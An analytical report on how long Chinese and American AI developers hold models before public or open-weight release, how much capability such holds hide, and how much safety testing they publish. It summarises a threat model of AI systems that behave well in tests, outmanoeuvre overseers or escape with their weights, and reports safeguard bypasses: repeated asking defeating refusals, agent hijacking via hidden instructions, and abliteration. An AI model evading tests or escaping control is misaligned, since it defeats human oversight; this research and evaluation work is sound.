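The figure also depends on what Li meant by finishing. He said the company built GLM-4.5 by first making three separate models and then distilling them into one. Z.ai therefore had much of GLM-4.5's ability, spread over three models, before the final one existed. Its staff could also have tested checkpoints of the final model during training. Li seems to have counted from the last training step. If he had counted from a near-final version, the hold could have been days or even weeks.

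Li did not mention any safety tests, before or after training ended. The earlier testing he described was research, in which Z.ai tried new ideas on models with 9 or 30 billion parameters because its 355-billion-parameter model was too large for experiments. About 90% of the ideas failed. When the hosts raised the problem of people becoming emotionally dependent on chatbots, he said few people at Z.ai were looking into it yet, because the company first had to catch up with models such as GPT-5. Z.ai may have run safety tests that did not come up in a conversation about speed, but by his account, there were only a few hours in which a bad result on the finished model could have delayed a release.

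### Two weeks for GLM-5.3

By June 2026, Z.ai was no longer releasing hosted access and weights at the same time. Dataconomy reported that subscribers to its paid coding plan got GLM-5.2 on 13 June, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) dates the open-weight release to 16 June. Anyone could buy the subscription, so Z.ai held back the weights three days longer than hosted access.

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, took longer. The company announced it on 14 August and said it would delay releasing the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety and security controls. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai gave access only to selected security partners, in controlled environments, because it considered the model so capable at finding and exploiting security flaws.

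Z.ai seems to have been partly surprised by these skills. Its model card, *GLM-5.3*, calls them "emergent" and reports that they developed faster than the company expected as it scaled up post-training. But Axios reported that Z.ai had deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities through practice in controlled environments. Both accounts could be right if Z.ai trained the model to find flaws and it improved even more at exploiting them. The scores on the card fit this explanation. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known vulnerabilities, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5, up from 77.2 for GLM-5.2. On ExploitBench, which tests whether it can turn flaws into working attacks, the score rose from 24.4 to 54.4.

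Z.ai published the weights 11 to 14 days after the announcement, depending on the source. noze's *GLM-5.3*, a review by an Italian technology company, says that Z.ai published them on 25 August, three days ahead of its own deadline. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* says that they came after two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners, which would be 28 August.

The full hold was longer, because Z.ai had a version of the model before announcing it. The card includes a benchmark result from an outside company, Proximal, dated the day of the announcement, so Proximal probably had access to the model before then. This was a change from 2025, when Li said that Z.ai did not let analysis companies evaluate a model first. GLM-5.3 has the same pre-trained base as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributes every improvement to post-training. If the company began that post-training after it finished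 GLM-5.2 in June, the hold was less than about 11 weeks, and probably much less, since the training took up part of that time.

Z.ai does not appear to have changed the model much during the delay. Axios reported a CyberGym score of 84.5% on the day of the announcement, and the model card gives the same score for the published weights. The score comes from a single run over 1,507 tasks, and a retrained model would be unlikely to match it to the decimal. Z.ai may instead have changed the model without repeating the test, and the card contains no safety test results that could show whether it did.

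The delay may have helped other organisations more than it helped Z.ai. Z.ai reviewed the model's security and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before it published the weights, according to The Business Times' *China’s top AI firms limit cyber capabilities in latest models*. It also opened a website for disclosing vulnerabilities on the day of the announcement. Z.ai claimed its GLM models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity, including some in the Linux kernel and in widely used VMware and Apache software. Models earlier than GLM-5.3 may have found many of these, so some organisations could have had much more than two weeks' warning.

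Two weeks is still short compared with the usual 90 days for fixing a flaw and the nine weeks that Landolt and colleagues allowed for installing a patch. An organisation that first heard of a flaw in mid-August might have written a patch by the time anyone could download GLM-5.3, but many of its users would not yet have installed the patch.

Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modify or use the model once the weights were public. It kept some control over large companies through the licence, though criminals would have no reason to respect it. According to noze, a business that sells access to the model and has revenue above $10 billion in any twelve months must pass a security review by Z.ai before any commercial use. Z.ai decides the scope and method of the review. Customers of the largest cloud companies could therefore wait longer for the model than people who download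 the weights.

### Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro

Moonshot delayed the weights of Kimi K3 for about as long as Z.ai delayed those of GLM-5.3, but apparently for different reasons. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) dates the model's release to 16 July. The weights followed on 27 July, according to Lv's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (2026), which matches the eleven-day gap in Commey's study. The delay was new for Moonshot, which had opened the API and published the weights of its previous model, Kimi K2.7-Code, on the same day in June, according to AESOP Academy (2026).

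Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page for the model, *Kimi-K3* (2026), counted down to a 27 July release and offered to email people when the weights went public. Moonshot could still have postponed the release if a test had gone badly, but it gave no sign that the date depended on any test.

Practical preparation is a more likely explanation for the eleven-day delay. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly three times as many as K2.7-Code, and a new architecture. Companies that host open-weight models often have to adapt their software to changes like these. Moonshot also published a detailed technical report and three pieces of its training infrastructure with the weights. The delay was a real hold on the weights, because customers were already using the model, but there is no good evidence that Moonshot spent the time on safety work. Moonshot has published nothing that dates the end of K3's training,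 so the length of any hold before 16 July is unknown.

Kimi K3.1 Pro is harder to date. Infobae's *Alibaba, Tencent y Moonshot AI quitaron a sus nuevos modelos de IA* (2026) places its release in October 2026 but doesn't give the day. That was 77 to 107 days after K3, but the interval doesn't show how long Moonshot held either model before release. Techkoll's *Tencent och Moonshot AI begränsar hackningsförmågan i öppna AI-modeller* (2026) describes K3.1 Pro as one of China's leading open models. This is weak evidence that the weights are public, because the article is an AI-written summary of other outlets' reporting. There is stronger evidence that Moonshot reduced the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks before releasing it.

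### Alibaba's Max models

Alibaba was already withholding the weights of some of its best models before 2026. Most of its Qwen models are open-weight. The largest usually have "Max" in their names, and Alibaba sold one of these, Qwen3-Max, only as a hosted service. Li used it as an example in the ChinaTalk interview, saying that Alibaba published some models and kept others closed "for selling".

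Alibaba continued to release both open-weight and closed models. *Qwen3.5 Outperforms Bigger Models, Leads Vision Benchmarks* describes a family of eight open-weight models. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* reports that the weights of Qwen3.7-Max were closed, like those of other top-tier Qwen models since late 2025.

Qwen3.8-Max was the exception. In July 2026 Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8, a 2.4-trillion-parameter model it claimed was second only to Anthropic's Fable 5. On 20 July, Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Alibaba says Qwen3.8 is the world’s No.2 AI model* that the company had published neither benchmark results nor weights. Alibaba (2026) announced the full launch on 3 August, with API access that day and the weights to follow the next week. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* dates the announcement to 2 August, reports that the weights came within a week, and calls Qwen3.8-Max the first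 Max model that anyone could download.

Alibaba published the weights about a week after opening the API and about three weeks after the preview. The one-week interval is the better minimum estimate of how long Alibaba held the finished weights, because it could have continued to train the model after the preview. The published version handled only text, while the hosted version also handled images.

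Alibaba returned to closed weights with its next flagship, Qwen4-Max. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, reports that the company opened a limited preview on 11 November and launched the model on 16 November. If access to the preview was restricted and the model was near-final, Alibaba held it for at least five days. Qwen4-Max has the same number of parameters as Qwen3.8-Max, whose weights Alibaba had recently published.

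Stan's article contrasts the closed Qwen4-Max with earlier Qwen flagships, whose weights were open. That is true of the largest Qwen3.5 models, but Qwen3.8-Max was the only recent Max model with open weights. Qwen3-Max and Qwen3.7-Max were closed, so keeping Qwen4-Max closed was a return to normal. The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals* reports that Alibaba promised smaller open versions soon, much as it had published smaller Qwen3 models while keeping the largest one closed.

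The table lists the dates for the three companies' recent models. The count for GLM-5.3 starts with the announcement, when only selected partners had access.

| Model | Hosted access in 2026 | Weights published | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.7-Code (Moonshot) | 12 June | 12 June | 0 |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | 13 June, for subscribers | 16 June | 3 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 16 July | 27 July | 11 |
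| Qwen3.8-Max (Alibaba) | 2 or 3 August | about a week later | about 7 |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | 14 August, for selected partners | 25 or 28 August | 11 or 14 |
| Qwen4-Max (Alibaba) | 16 November | not published | no end date |

The waits for weights grew longer between June and August, but only Z.ai publicly tied its delay to safety. Alibaba has not published the weights of Qwen4-Max, and its promise of smaller versions suggests it does not plan to.

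### Abilities removed before release

By November, Chinese developers had a way to make a model less dangerous without delaying its release. Tencent, which owns WeChat, reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it at the start of the month, The Business Times reported. Moonshot did something similar with K3.1 Pro, and Alibaba with Qwen4-Max. All three kept or improved their models' ability to defend software. The reports link these choices to recent hacking incidents and to export rules Beijing proposed in October.

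Limiting a model's attack skills can lengthen the hold only if a company does it after training. Alibaba filtered the training data instead. Stan reports that the company kept material on defensive tasks, such as finding and fixing software flaws, and removed material meant to improve attack skills. Filtering happens before or during training, so it does not add time between the end of training and release. It also means the company need not have a stronger version of the same model internally.

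A developer could instead train a model on everything and remove the dangerous skills afterward. That would take more time, and the company would hold the more dangerous version in the meantime. The Business Times' description of Tencent reducing Hy4's functions could be read this way. But Kiến Thức's *Alibaba phát hành rộng rãi mô hình AI Qwen4-Max* reports that Tencent limited Hy4's cybersecurity training to defensive purposes, which sounds like Alibaba's method. Moonshot has said only that it deliberately reduced K3.1 Pro's ability to attack, so it is unclear to outsiders whether it changed the training data or a finished model.

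Willison (2026) described Tencent's Hy4 Preview as an open-weight model available on Hugging Face. Alibaba withheld its model's weights even though it had filtered the training data, so it is difficult to attribute that decision to cyber risk. If the filtering worked, the weights would be less dangerous to publish than those of an unfiltered model. Alibaba may have doubted that the filtering worked well enough, or it may have wanted to sell access to its best model, as it had before.

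Most claims about the results come from the companies themselves. ABC Color's *Alibaba presenta su nuevo modelo de IA, Qwen4-Max* (2026) quotes Alibaba as saying that its in-house experts found substantially better cyber defence and much stronger protection against offensive use. Alibaba also added training to reduce chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and said that its internal evaluations found no evidence that the model would significantly help users with dangerous tasks. Alibaba gave no dates for the review, so its account does not show how long it held the finished model.

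Filtering cannot completely separate attack from defence, because both begin with finding a flaw, a skill Alibaba deliberately kept. Filtering is meant to hinder only the attacker's next step, writing an exploit. Someone who downloads an open-weight model such as Hy4 could also try to teach it the missing skills. When OpenAI tried this with gpt-oss, the model's hacking scores changed little, but gpt-oss was a weaker model and the training data was small. Li Xiaojian of Fangcun AI, who was not connected with Z.ai's Li, told The Business Times that removing offensive material strikes a good balance between cost and effectiveness, "but it's not perfect".

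## Whether fast releasers hide less capability

A developer that publishes a model within hours of finishing it keeps that model private only briefly, so a short hold looks like evidence that the developer has little hidden capability. The strength of that evidence depends on what the developer's best model is compared with. A developer has an internal lead if that model is better than its own best public model, and a market lead if it is better than every public model. Any developer with a finished, improved model awaiting release has an internal lead, but only one near the frontier, the highest level any company has reached, can have a market lead.

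DeepSeek's V4 shows that a developer can hold a model back without hiding much capability. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on it and GPT-5 scores 150. V4 Pro scored 149.2 on its release in April 2026, up from 146.5 for V3.2. Chipmakers reportedly had a version of V4 by the end of February. Even if that version was already as strong as the April one, it was less than three points ahead of V3.2 and had no lead over competitors' released models. GPT-5 had been on sale since August 2025, and GPT-5.3 Codex, released on 5 February, was seven points ahead of V4.

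The table repeats this comparison for other models, using Epoch's scores and release dates. The last column gives the longest time a developer could have had each model at full strength without having anything better than the public could already buy.

| Model | Release | ECI | First public model to score as high | Days earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 20 January 2025 | 139.7 | o1, 17 December 2024 | 34 |
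| Muse Spark (Meta) | 8 April 2026 | 152.6 | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | 141 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24 April 2026 | 149.2 | GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | 260 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 9 June 2026 | 162.5 | none | 0 |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | 16 June 2026 | 152.0 | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | 210 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 16 July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro, 5 March 2026 | 133 |
| Qwen3.8-Max (Alibaba) | 2 August 2026 | 156.4 | GPT-5.4 Pro, 5 March 2026 | 150 |

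Even if Moonshot finished Kimi K3 in early March and held it for more than four months, it would not have had a better model than GPT-5.4 Pro. Similarly, if Zuckerberg was referring to Muse Spark, a closed model, when he described a delay of several months, Meta may have held it that long without hiding any capability the public could not get elsewhere.

These figures are rough, because Epoch AI revises its scores as new benchmark results come in. In its May 2026 data, Epoch gave Muse Spark a score of 155.1, and Meta's margin under that edition's scores is 62 days instead of 141. The index also averages many skills, so a developer could trail overall and still lead in one, such as hacking.

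A frontier company's internal lead can also be much larger than its market lead. Fable 5 scored 4.8 points above Anthropic's previous best public model, Claude Opus 4.8, but only 0.8 above OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. Epoch's list has no score for Mythos Preview. If Mythos Preview was about as capable as Fable 5, Anthropic had a market lead of about four points when it announced the model on 7 April. OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5 sixteen days later would have cut that lead to less than one point while Anthropic was still withholding Mythos Preview.

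### How far open-weight models trail

The usual measure of the distance between open and closed developers is the open-closed lag. Epoch AI calculated it for each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It took the open-weight model with the highest ECI score that day and found the latest date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better. The lag is the number of days from that date to the day in question.

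To allow for uncertainty in the scores, Epoch resampled its benchmark results many times and recalculated the index each time. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the older model in at least 5% of these samples. The average lag by this test was four months. The test is generous to open-weight models, and the lag grew to six months when Epoch required a strictly higher score. The average difference in score was 8 points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11), about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch's previous estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was a lag of three months and a difference of about 7 points.

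Epoch gives two reasons why four months may be too short. First, open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, possibly because their developers tune them more heavily to public ones. Second, Epoch can score only models with enough public results, and the leading closed labs do not always release their best models.

The second reason follows directly from how Epoch measures the lag, which runs from one release to another. To get the time between the dates when the two developers finished their models, one has to correct for both holds:

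time between finishing dates = open-closed lag + closed hold − open hold

Suppose an open model is released four months after a closed one. If the closed laboratory held its model for 28 days, the minimum for OpenAI's GPT-5, and the open developer published within hours of finishing, the closed laboratory finished about five months earlier. If the open developer instead held its model for 55 days, the minimum for V4, the gap between finishing dates falls to about three months.

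The gap is wider on private tests, where developers cannot train on the questions. In 2026, open-weight models trailed by roughly eight to ten months on private tests and four to six months on public ones. Some of the difference may come from how the models are tested. Evaluators often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score.

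Government tests of hacking skill also found lags at or above Epoch's average. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, UK AISI gave models 70 short tasks, from ones a technically minded beginner could do to ones that need ten years of experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier.

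The institute also ran the models through simulated attacks on whole networks. One requires 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier, and V4 Pro did worse than the older Claude Sonnet 4.5. UK AISI therefore puts the lag at four to seven months, down from the six to ten months it measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer of those tests. It warns that the trend does not show whether open-weight developers will soon match the large jumps it saw in April 2026 from Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

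Other estimates vary more widely. CAISI placed V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier, close to the 260 days in the table above. Epoch AI calculated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from 4 to 14 months. Epoch made this estimate before any Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, and Kimi K3 has since beaten o3 by ten points.

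A company's market lead can depend as much on the choice of index as on how long it held the model. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used the Artificial Analysis index and found that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, which was released 3.4 months earlier. On Epoch's index, GLM-5.2 is more than four points below GPT-5.4, and its nearest equal is seven months old.

### How many points a hold hides

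The pace of progress gives a rough idea of how much capability a hold keeps from the public. Epoch AI found that the highest public ECI score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI put the pace since April 2024 at about 15 points a year, up from about 8 before. For a company at the frontier, the calculation is:

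points hidden = points gained per year × months held ÷ 12

At 14 to 15 points a year, a one-month hold hides about 1.2 points and a 3.5-month hold hides about 4. The longer hold is close to the 105 days between the first wide use of Mythos Preview inside Anthropic and the launch of Fable 5. Four points is about half the average gap between the best open-weight and closed models.

The formula gives an average, because companies release models in jumps. The strongest version of GPT-5.5 scored 3.2 points above GPT-5.4 Pro, so OpenAI had about three points hidden while it held the finished model, which was at least 21 days. After the launch it had none hidden until it finished something better. If a company makes equal jumps at regular intervals and holds each model for the same time, its average hidden capability over the whole period equals the formula's result.

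The formula also assumes that a company improves its models internally at the same pace as the public frontier. If the company is moving faster in private, perhaps because it uses its best model for its own research, the formula's figure would be too low. The formula would overstate a company's market lead if competitors released strong models during the hold, as OpenAI did during Anthropic's.

When progress is faster, a hold of the same length hides more capability, because the company improves its models further in that time. At the 8 points a year that Epoch measured before April 2024, a 3.5-month hold would have hidden 2.3 points. At 30 points a year, it would hide almost 9, more than today's average gap between open and closed models.

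A difference of a point or two is also hard to detect. Epoch's 90% interval for GPT-5.5 Pro runs from 159.0 to 164.9, so the index cannot reliably distinguish companies that hold models for one month from those that hold them for two.

By the same arithmetic, how long a trailing company holds a model is a poor measure of its lead over the market. An open-weight developer whose model is 8 points behind the frontier at release would need to have held it for six to seven months to have had anything better than the public could buy.

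### The case against delaying only public release

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, worries about the gap between the models companies use internally and the ones they sell. A tentative post on AI Futures Notes argues that companies and governments should not delay a public release unless they also slow development and internal use.

The argument concerns AI systems that can do AI research without human help. A company uses such a system internally to build a stronger successor, then either releases the successor or uses it to build the next one. The most dangerous outcome is a system that tries to take power, for its own ends or on behalf of a small group. Even if that would happen only after release, intervening at release may be too late, because the system that did the research has already shaped its successor's goals. By the time the company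 tests the successor, the new system may be able to behave well in tests, outmanoeuvre the people deciding whether to release it, or escape with its own weights. Competition would also push the company to release such a useful system.

On this view, a test before public release comes too late, and delaying the release also does harm. Officials and the public learn late what AI can do, fewer people share in the power it gives, and safety researchers outside the company have to work with weaker models. In *AI 2027*, only one company and a few senior officials see the fastest progress, while public products are months behind, and this contributes to a weak response. The author thinks that giving access only to selected partners, as in Project Glasswing, misses most of the benefits of full release. The group would prefer companies to release models that can nearly or fully automate AI research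 before using them in their own research.

The author tentatively concludes that Anthropic should have released Mythos Preview soon after training it, because it did not pose a significant risk of global catastrophe.

The claim that internal use is the critical stage is stronger than the claim that delaying release does harm. A company could take internal risks seriously and still hold a model back from the public. The harm comes from the public not knowing how advanced AI has become, and the post's main evidence that wider access would lead to a better response is a scenario the group wrote itself. The argument also concerns companies whose models are ahead of the market. Delaying a model that is weaker than what others already sell, as DeepSeek may have done with V4, does not mislead the public about how advanced AI has become.

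### Misuse and other objections

Public release gives criminals and hostile governments the same model as everyone else. The author accepts that delaying the first models with a real risk of catastrophic misuse would probably reduce that risk in the short term. The author is less sure of the effect over the next one to five years, because releasing models step by step shows people the risks and equips more defenders. In the long run, the author expects delay to be harmful, though not with confidence. If the worst weapons are ones that future AI systems invent, how well society has handled the whole transition will matter more than whether it delayed one model.

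This reply treats only catastrophe as a reason to wait, but smaller harms, such as a wave of attacks on hospitals or small companies, would also be a good reason. The danger also differs by field. The author thinks attackers have a bigger advantage over defenders in biology than in cybersecurity, but that refusals can limit biological misuse without hampering defenders much.

The reply is even weaker for open weights. Releasing in steps works if the developer can learn from misuse and respond, and it has few ways to respond once the weights are public. When V4 Pro refused some of UK AISI's hacking tasks, the institute's testers got past the refusals by asking a few more times. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed help with writing exploits, and The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 assisted with offensive cyber operations without refusing.

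Open-weight models have so far been less useful to attackers than the best closed ones. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) concluded that K3 was significantly less capable than the newest closed models. On a benchmark of 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder. UK AISI sees the lag as time for defenders to prepare, much like the head start Project Glasswing gave its partners.

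The post describes a strategy to maximize this preparation time, in which companies would never let a public release advance the frontier and would give defenders a large, lasting lead. The author thinks it might be the best near-term approach to misuse, but that it would take discipline and cost companies a lot of money. If a much stronger model then reached the public all at once, society might be less prepared than if it had seen steady improvements.

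The author thinks faster AI research is plausibly the biggest drawback of public release. Competitors can use a released model in their own research or train their models on its outputs, which speeds up the whole field and shrinks the leader's lead. The author suggests that developers could block the use of public models for frontier AI research, as Anthropic has started trying to do. The author still thinks the benefits of release are greater, but doesn't estimate the benefits or the drawbacks.

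The author accepts that delaying public release could also be a step towards delaying internal use, and asks people who support a public delay for that reason to say so.

For hosted models, much of the disagreement would disappear if companies blocked the most dangerous abilities before release, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. The public could then see most of what the model can do, and attackers would get less help.

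### What fast releasers keep back

Companies known for quick, open releases also have models that people cannot download. Alibaba kept the weights of Qwen3.7-Max private. Epoch gave that model a score of 153.6, compared with 151.0 for Kimi K2.6, the strongest open-weight model it had scored by then. Meta plans to keep Muse Wonder closed. Customers can use both models through a hosted service, so neither company is hiding their capabilities.

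A developer can hide more capability during a long preview. DeepSeek released a public preview of V4 in April that scored 149.2, and replaced it 111 days later with a general release that scored 155.2. On 31 July, it released V4 Flash 0731, a smaller model that scored 154.4, five points above the April version of V4 Pro. For at least part of the summer, DeepSeek must therefore have had unreleased versions better than anything it offered. Its internal lead may have reached several points, more than the formula's average for a frontier company that holds models for a month. The best public model then scored 162.5, so DeepSeek still did not lead the market.

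Trailing developers can also make larger gains between models. Kimi K3 scored 6.3 points above Moonshot's previous best, twice the gain OpenAI made with the strongest version of GPT-5.5. For however long Moonshot held the finished K3, its best internal model was further ahead of what customers could use than OpenAI's was before it released GPT-5.5. Z.ai's practice of publishing within hours, if Li described it accurately, kept this kind of lead short, but the size of the lead still depended on how much the model had improved.

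A short hold is therefore good evidence that a company has not had an internal lead for long. It is better evidence about a market lead for OpenAI and Anthropic than for other developers, because these two have had models that beat everything on sale, and each extra month they wait hides about one more point. Even for them, it covers only the models they eventually release. Mythos Preview never reached the public, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and Fable 5's filters block some of its strongest skills, so a company that releases quickly could still have a good deal of hidden capability.

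How long DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, Z.ai and Meta hold their models has mostly not mattered, because they had no market lead. It would start to matter if one of them came as close to the frontier as DeepSeek did with R1, when a five-week hold would have been enough to put DeepSeek ahead of everything on sale.

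## Whether fast releasers test less

A developer that publishes a model within hours of finishing it has almost no time to test it first. It may still have tested checkpoints during training, and other people can test the model once it is public. A wait of several months may be spent on something other than testing. Outsiders can judge only by published results, which show that Chinese developers publish much less about safety than OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind but are weaker evidence of how much any developer tests.

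### What nine Chinese developers publish

In October 2026 SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, reported that leading Chinese developers rarely publish safety results. It reviewed 857 models that Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun had released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It matched a published safety result to only 31 specific models (3.6%), according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. Nine models (1.1%) had such a result at or before launch. DeepSeek's R1, whose results appeared 240 days after its weights, is probably one of the other 22.

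SemiAnalysis counted only specific results for a named model, from tests of such things as harmful output, jailbreak resistance, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. It did not count general statements that the developer had safety-trained or evaluated the model. Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) reports that the researchers searched model cards, launch notes and technical reports for a figure or a substantive conclusion. They did not apply the flagship's results to a model's other sizes and versions.

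These rules lower the percentage. If Alibaba had published safety results for only the largest of its eight open Qwen3.5 models, the family would count as one in eight, even if the smaller models behaved much like the largest. The total also includes 116 research models. The share of model families with some published safety result is therefore probably higher than 3.6%. SemiAnalysis warned against ranking the companies by their percentages, because each company names versions and sizes differently.

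A missing result also doesn't prove that nobody ran a test. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 releases, but it measured public disclosure, not internal testing, as Baptista notes in *Selon un rapport, les développeurs chinois d'IA*. Some tests can't be matched to a model. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes an evaluation that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-linked research institute, released in July 2025. It covered two models from DeepSeek, nine from Alibaba and four from Z.ai. The institute rated nine of the 15 as medium risk, but it has published most of its test results without naming the models.

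SemiAnalysis also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published dangerous-capability tests covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. This finding is harder to attribute to the counting rules, because one flagship with a full report would have changed it. Concordia's assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro came out after the count closed.

### American and European developers

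SemiAnalysis gave no matching figure for American companies, so we don't know how far below them 3.6% is. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish system cards or similar reports for some of their major launches, but a count of every size and minor version they have released since 2021 would probably include many models without one.

The nearest thing to an international comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), in which independent experts grade companies on their safety practices. The December 2025 edition found a clear gap between a leading group of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and a trailing group of xAI, Meta, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba, including in what they disclose about risk assessment. Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test* reports that all three Chinese companies received grades in the D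 range and that none had a public safety framework, though the reviewers commended some practices that Chinese rules require, such as labelling AI-generated content and reporting incidents.

Two of the five trailing companies, Meta and xAI, are American. Meta was publishing the weights of its main models at the time, while xAI mostly sold closed ones, so neither country nor openness fully separates the two groups. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral. It also criticized the leading American companies' safety frameworks for sometimes lacking numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions.

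An American developer could also fail SemiAnalysis's test. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* recorded in July 2025 that Meta had reported expert-designed tests for chemical, biological and similar weapons, but without details or figures. For Anthropic, it listed 58 capture-the-flag challenges, three simulated networks and 39 challenges from the Cybench benchmark for hacking alone.

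The index has the same weakness as SemiAnalysis's count, because the experts can grade only what they know about. A company that tests thoroughly and publishes nothing would do badly on both.

### What outsiders found in GLM-5.2

GLM-5.2 is a useful case because several groups tested it independently. SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, tested it on offensive hacking and dual-use biology, meaning knowledge that can serve medicine or weapons. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on these subjects and refused none of the tasks. Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark with it.

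The contrast in refusals is strong evidence about safeguards but weaker evidence about testing. Anthropic must have tested Opus 4.7 on requests like these to make it refuse so reliably. Z.ai may not have tested GLM-5.2 on them, or it may have known that the model would help and released it anyway. The unfinished benchmark also weakens the capability comparison, because SaferAI could not have had a complete hacking score for Opus 4.7 to compare with GLM-5.2's.

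CAISI found more safeguards in GLM-5.2 than SaferAI did. The model refused most of CAISI's 30 clearly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks. But it never refused on ten tasks that asked it to build working exploits without stating a malicious purpose. SaferAI's tasks were probably closer to these ten. Z.ai seems to have trained the model to recognize bad intentions, so attackers can avoid refusals by not stating theirs.

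CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that the model reads while doing a task. None of the public attacks it tried worked on GLM-5.2. The model held out longer than other open-weight models against attacks that CAISI developed automatically, but not as long as the American closed models. Z.ai had reported no results on hacking, hijacking or safeguards for this model.

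In biology, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested and much more often than the American ones. *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark of how reliably models refuse dangerous biological requests, also placed GLM-5.2 in between. GLM-5.2 scored 33.4%, compared with 73.4% for GPT-5 and 5.6% for DeepSeek V3.1, the lowest score of any model. The best open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, scored 47.1%, about the same as the closed models GPT-5 mini (46.9%), o3-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. A model's size and age therefore matter as well as whether its developer publishes the weights.

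AISI also reports that safeguards hardly impeded its hacking tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

CAISI treats its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2, because anyone with the weights can also remove the refusals. One method is abliteration, which edits the weights directly instead of training the model further.

### More testers, but later

GLM-5.2's record supports the argument that open weights invite more outside testing. Within nine days of its release, two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, had found it on par with leading American models on cybersecurity benchmarks, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). CAISI dated its report 8 July, 22 days after release, though the report includes a figure from 17 July. In Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the model often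 completed the early stages of long attacks but did not finish any of them, a limit that short tests could miss.

CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own servers. Testers of closed models have fewer options before release. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that they often share a single connection and soon reach its usage cap. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that testers "have to stay on [the companies'] good side" because access is voluntary.

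Closed models can be hard to test after release too, because they refuse requests. *CyberDualEval* (2026) tried ten models on 1,290 cybersecurity requests. Five of the seven closed models refused every request for an exploit or a proof of concept (a short program that demonstrates a flaw), including 157 lower-risk requests for a proof of concept. A sixth, GPT-5.6 Terra, refused only 6 of those 157 and 35 of the 273 higher-risk requests. Such widespread refusals may be good for safety, but they prevent outsiders from measuring what a model could do for someone who bypassed them. CAISI avoided the problem by testing versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with some safeguards switched off, which most testers cannot get.

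Open-weight models can also be cheaper to test. UK AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, one long simulated attack costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Researchers can also use the weights to study a model's internal workings, as the institute does in some of its safety research.

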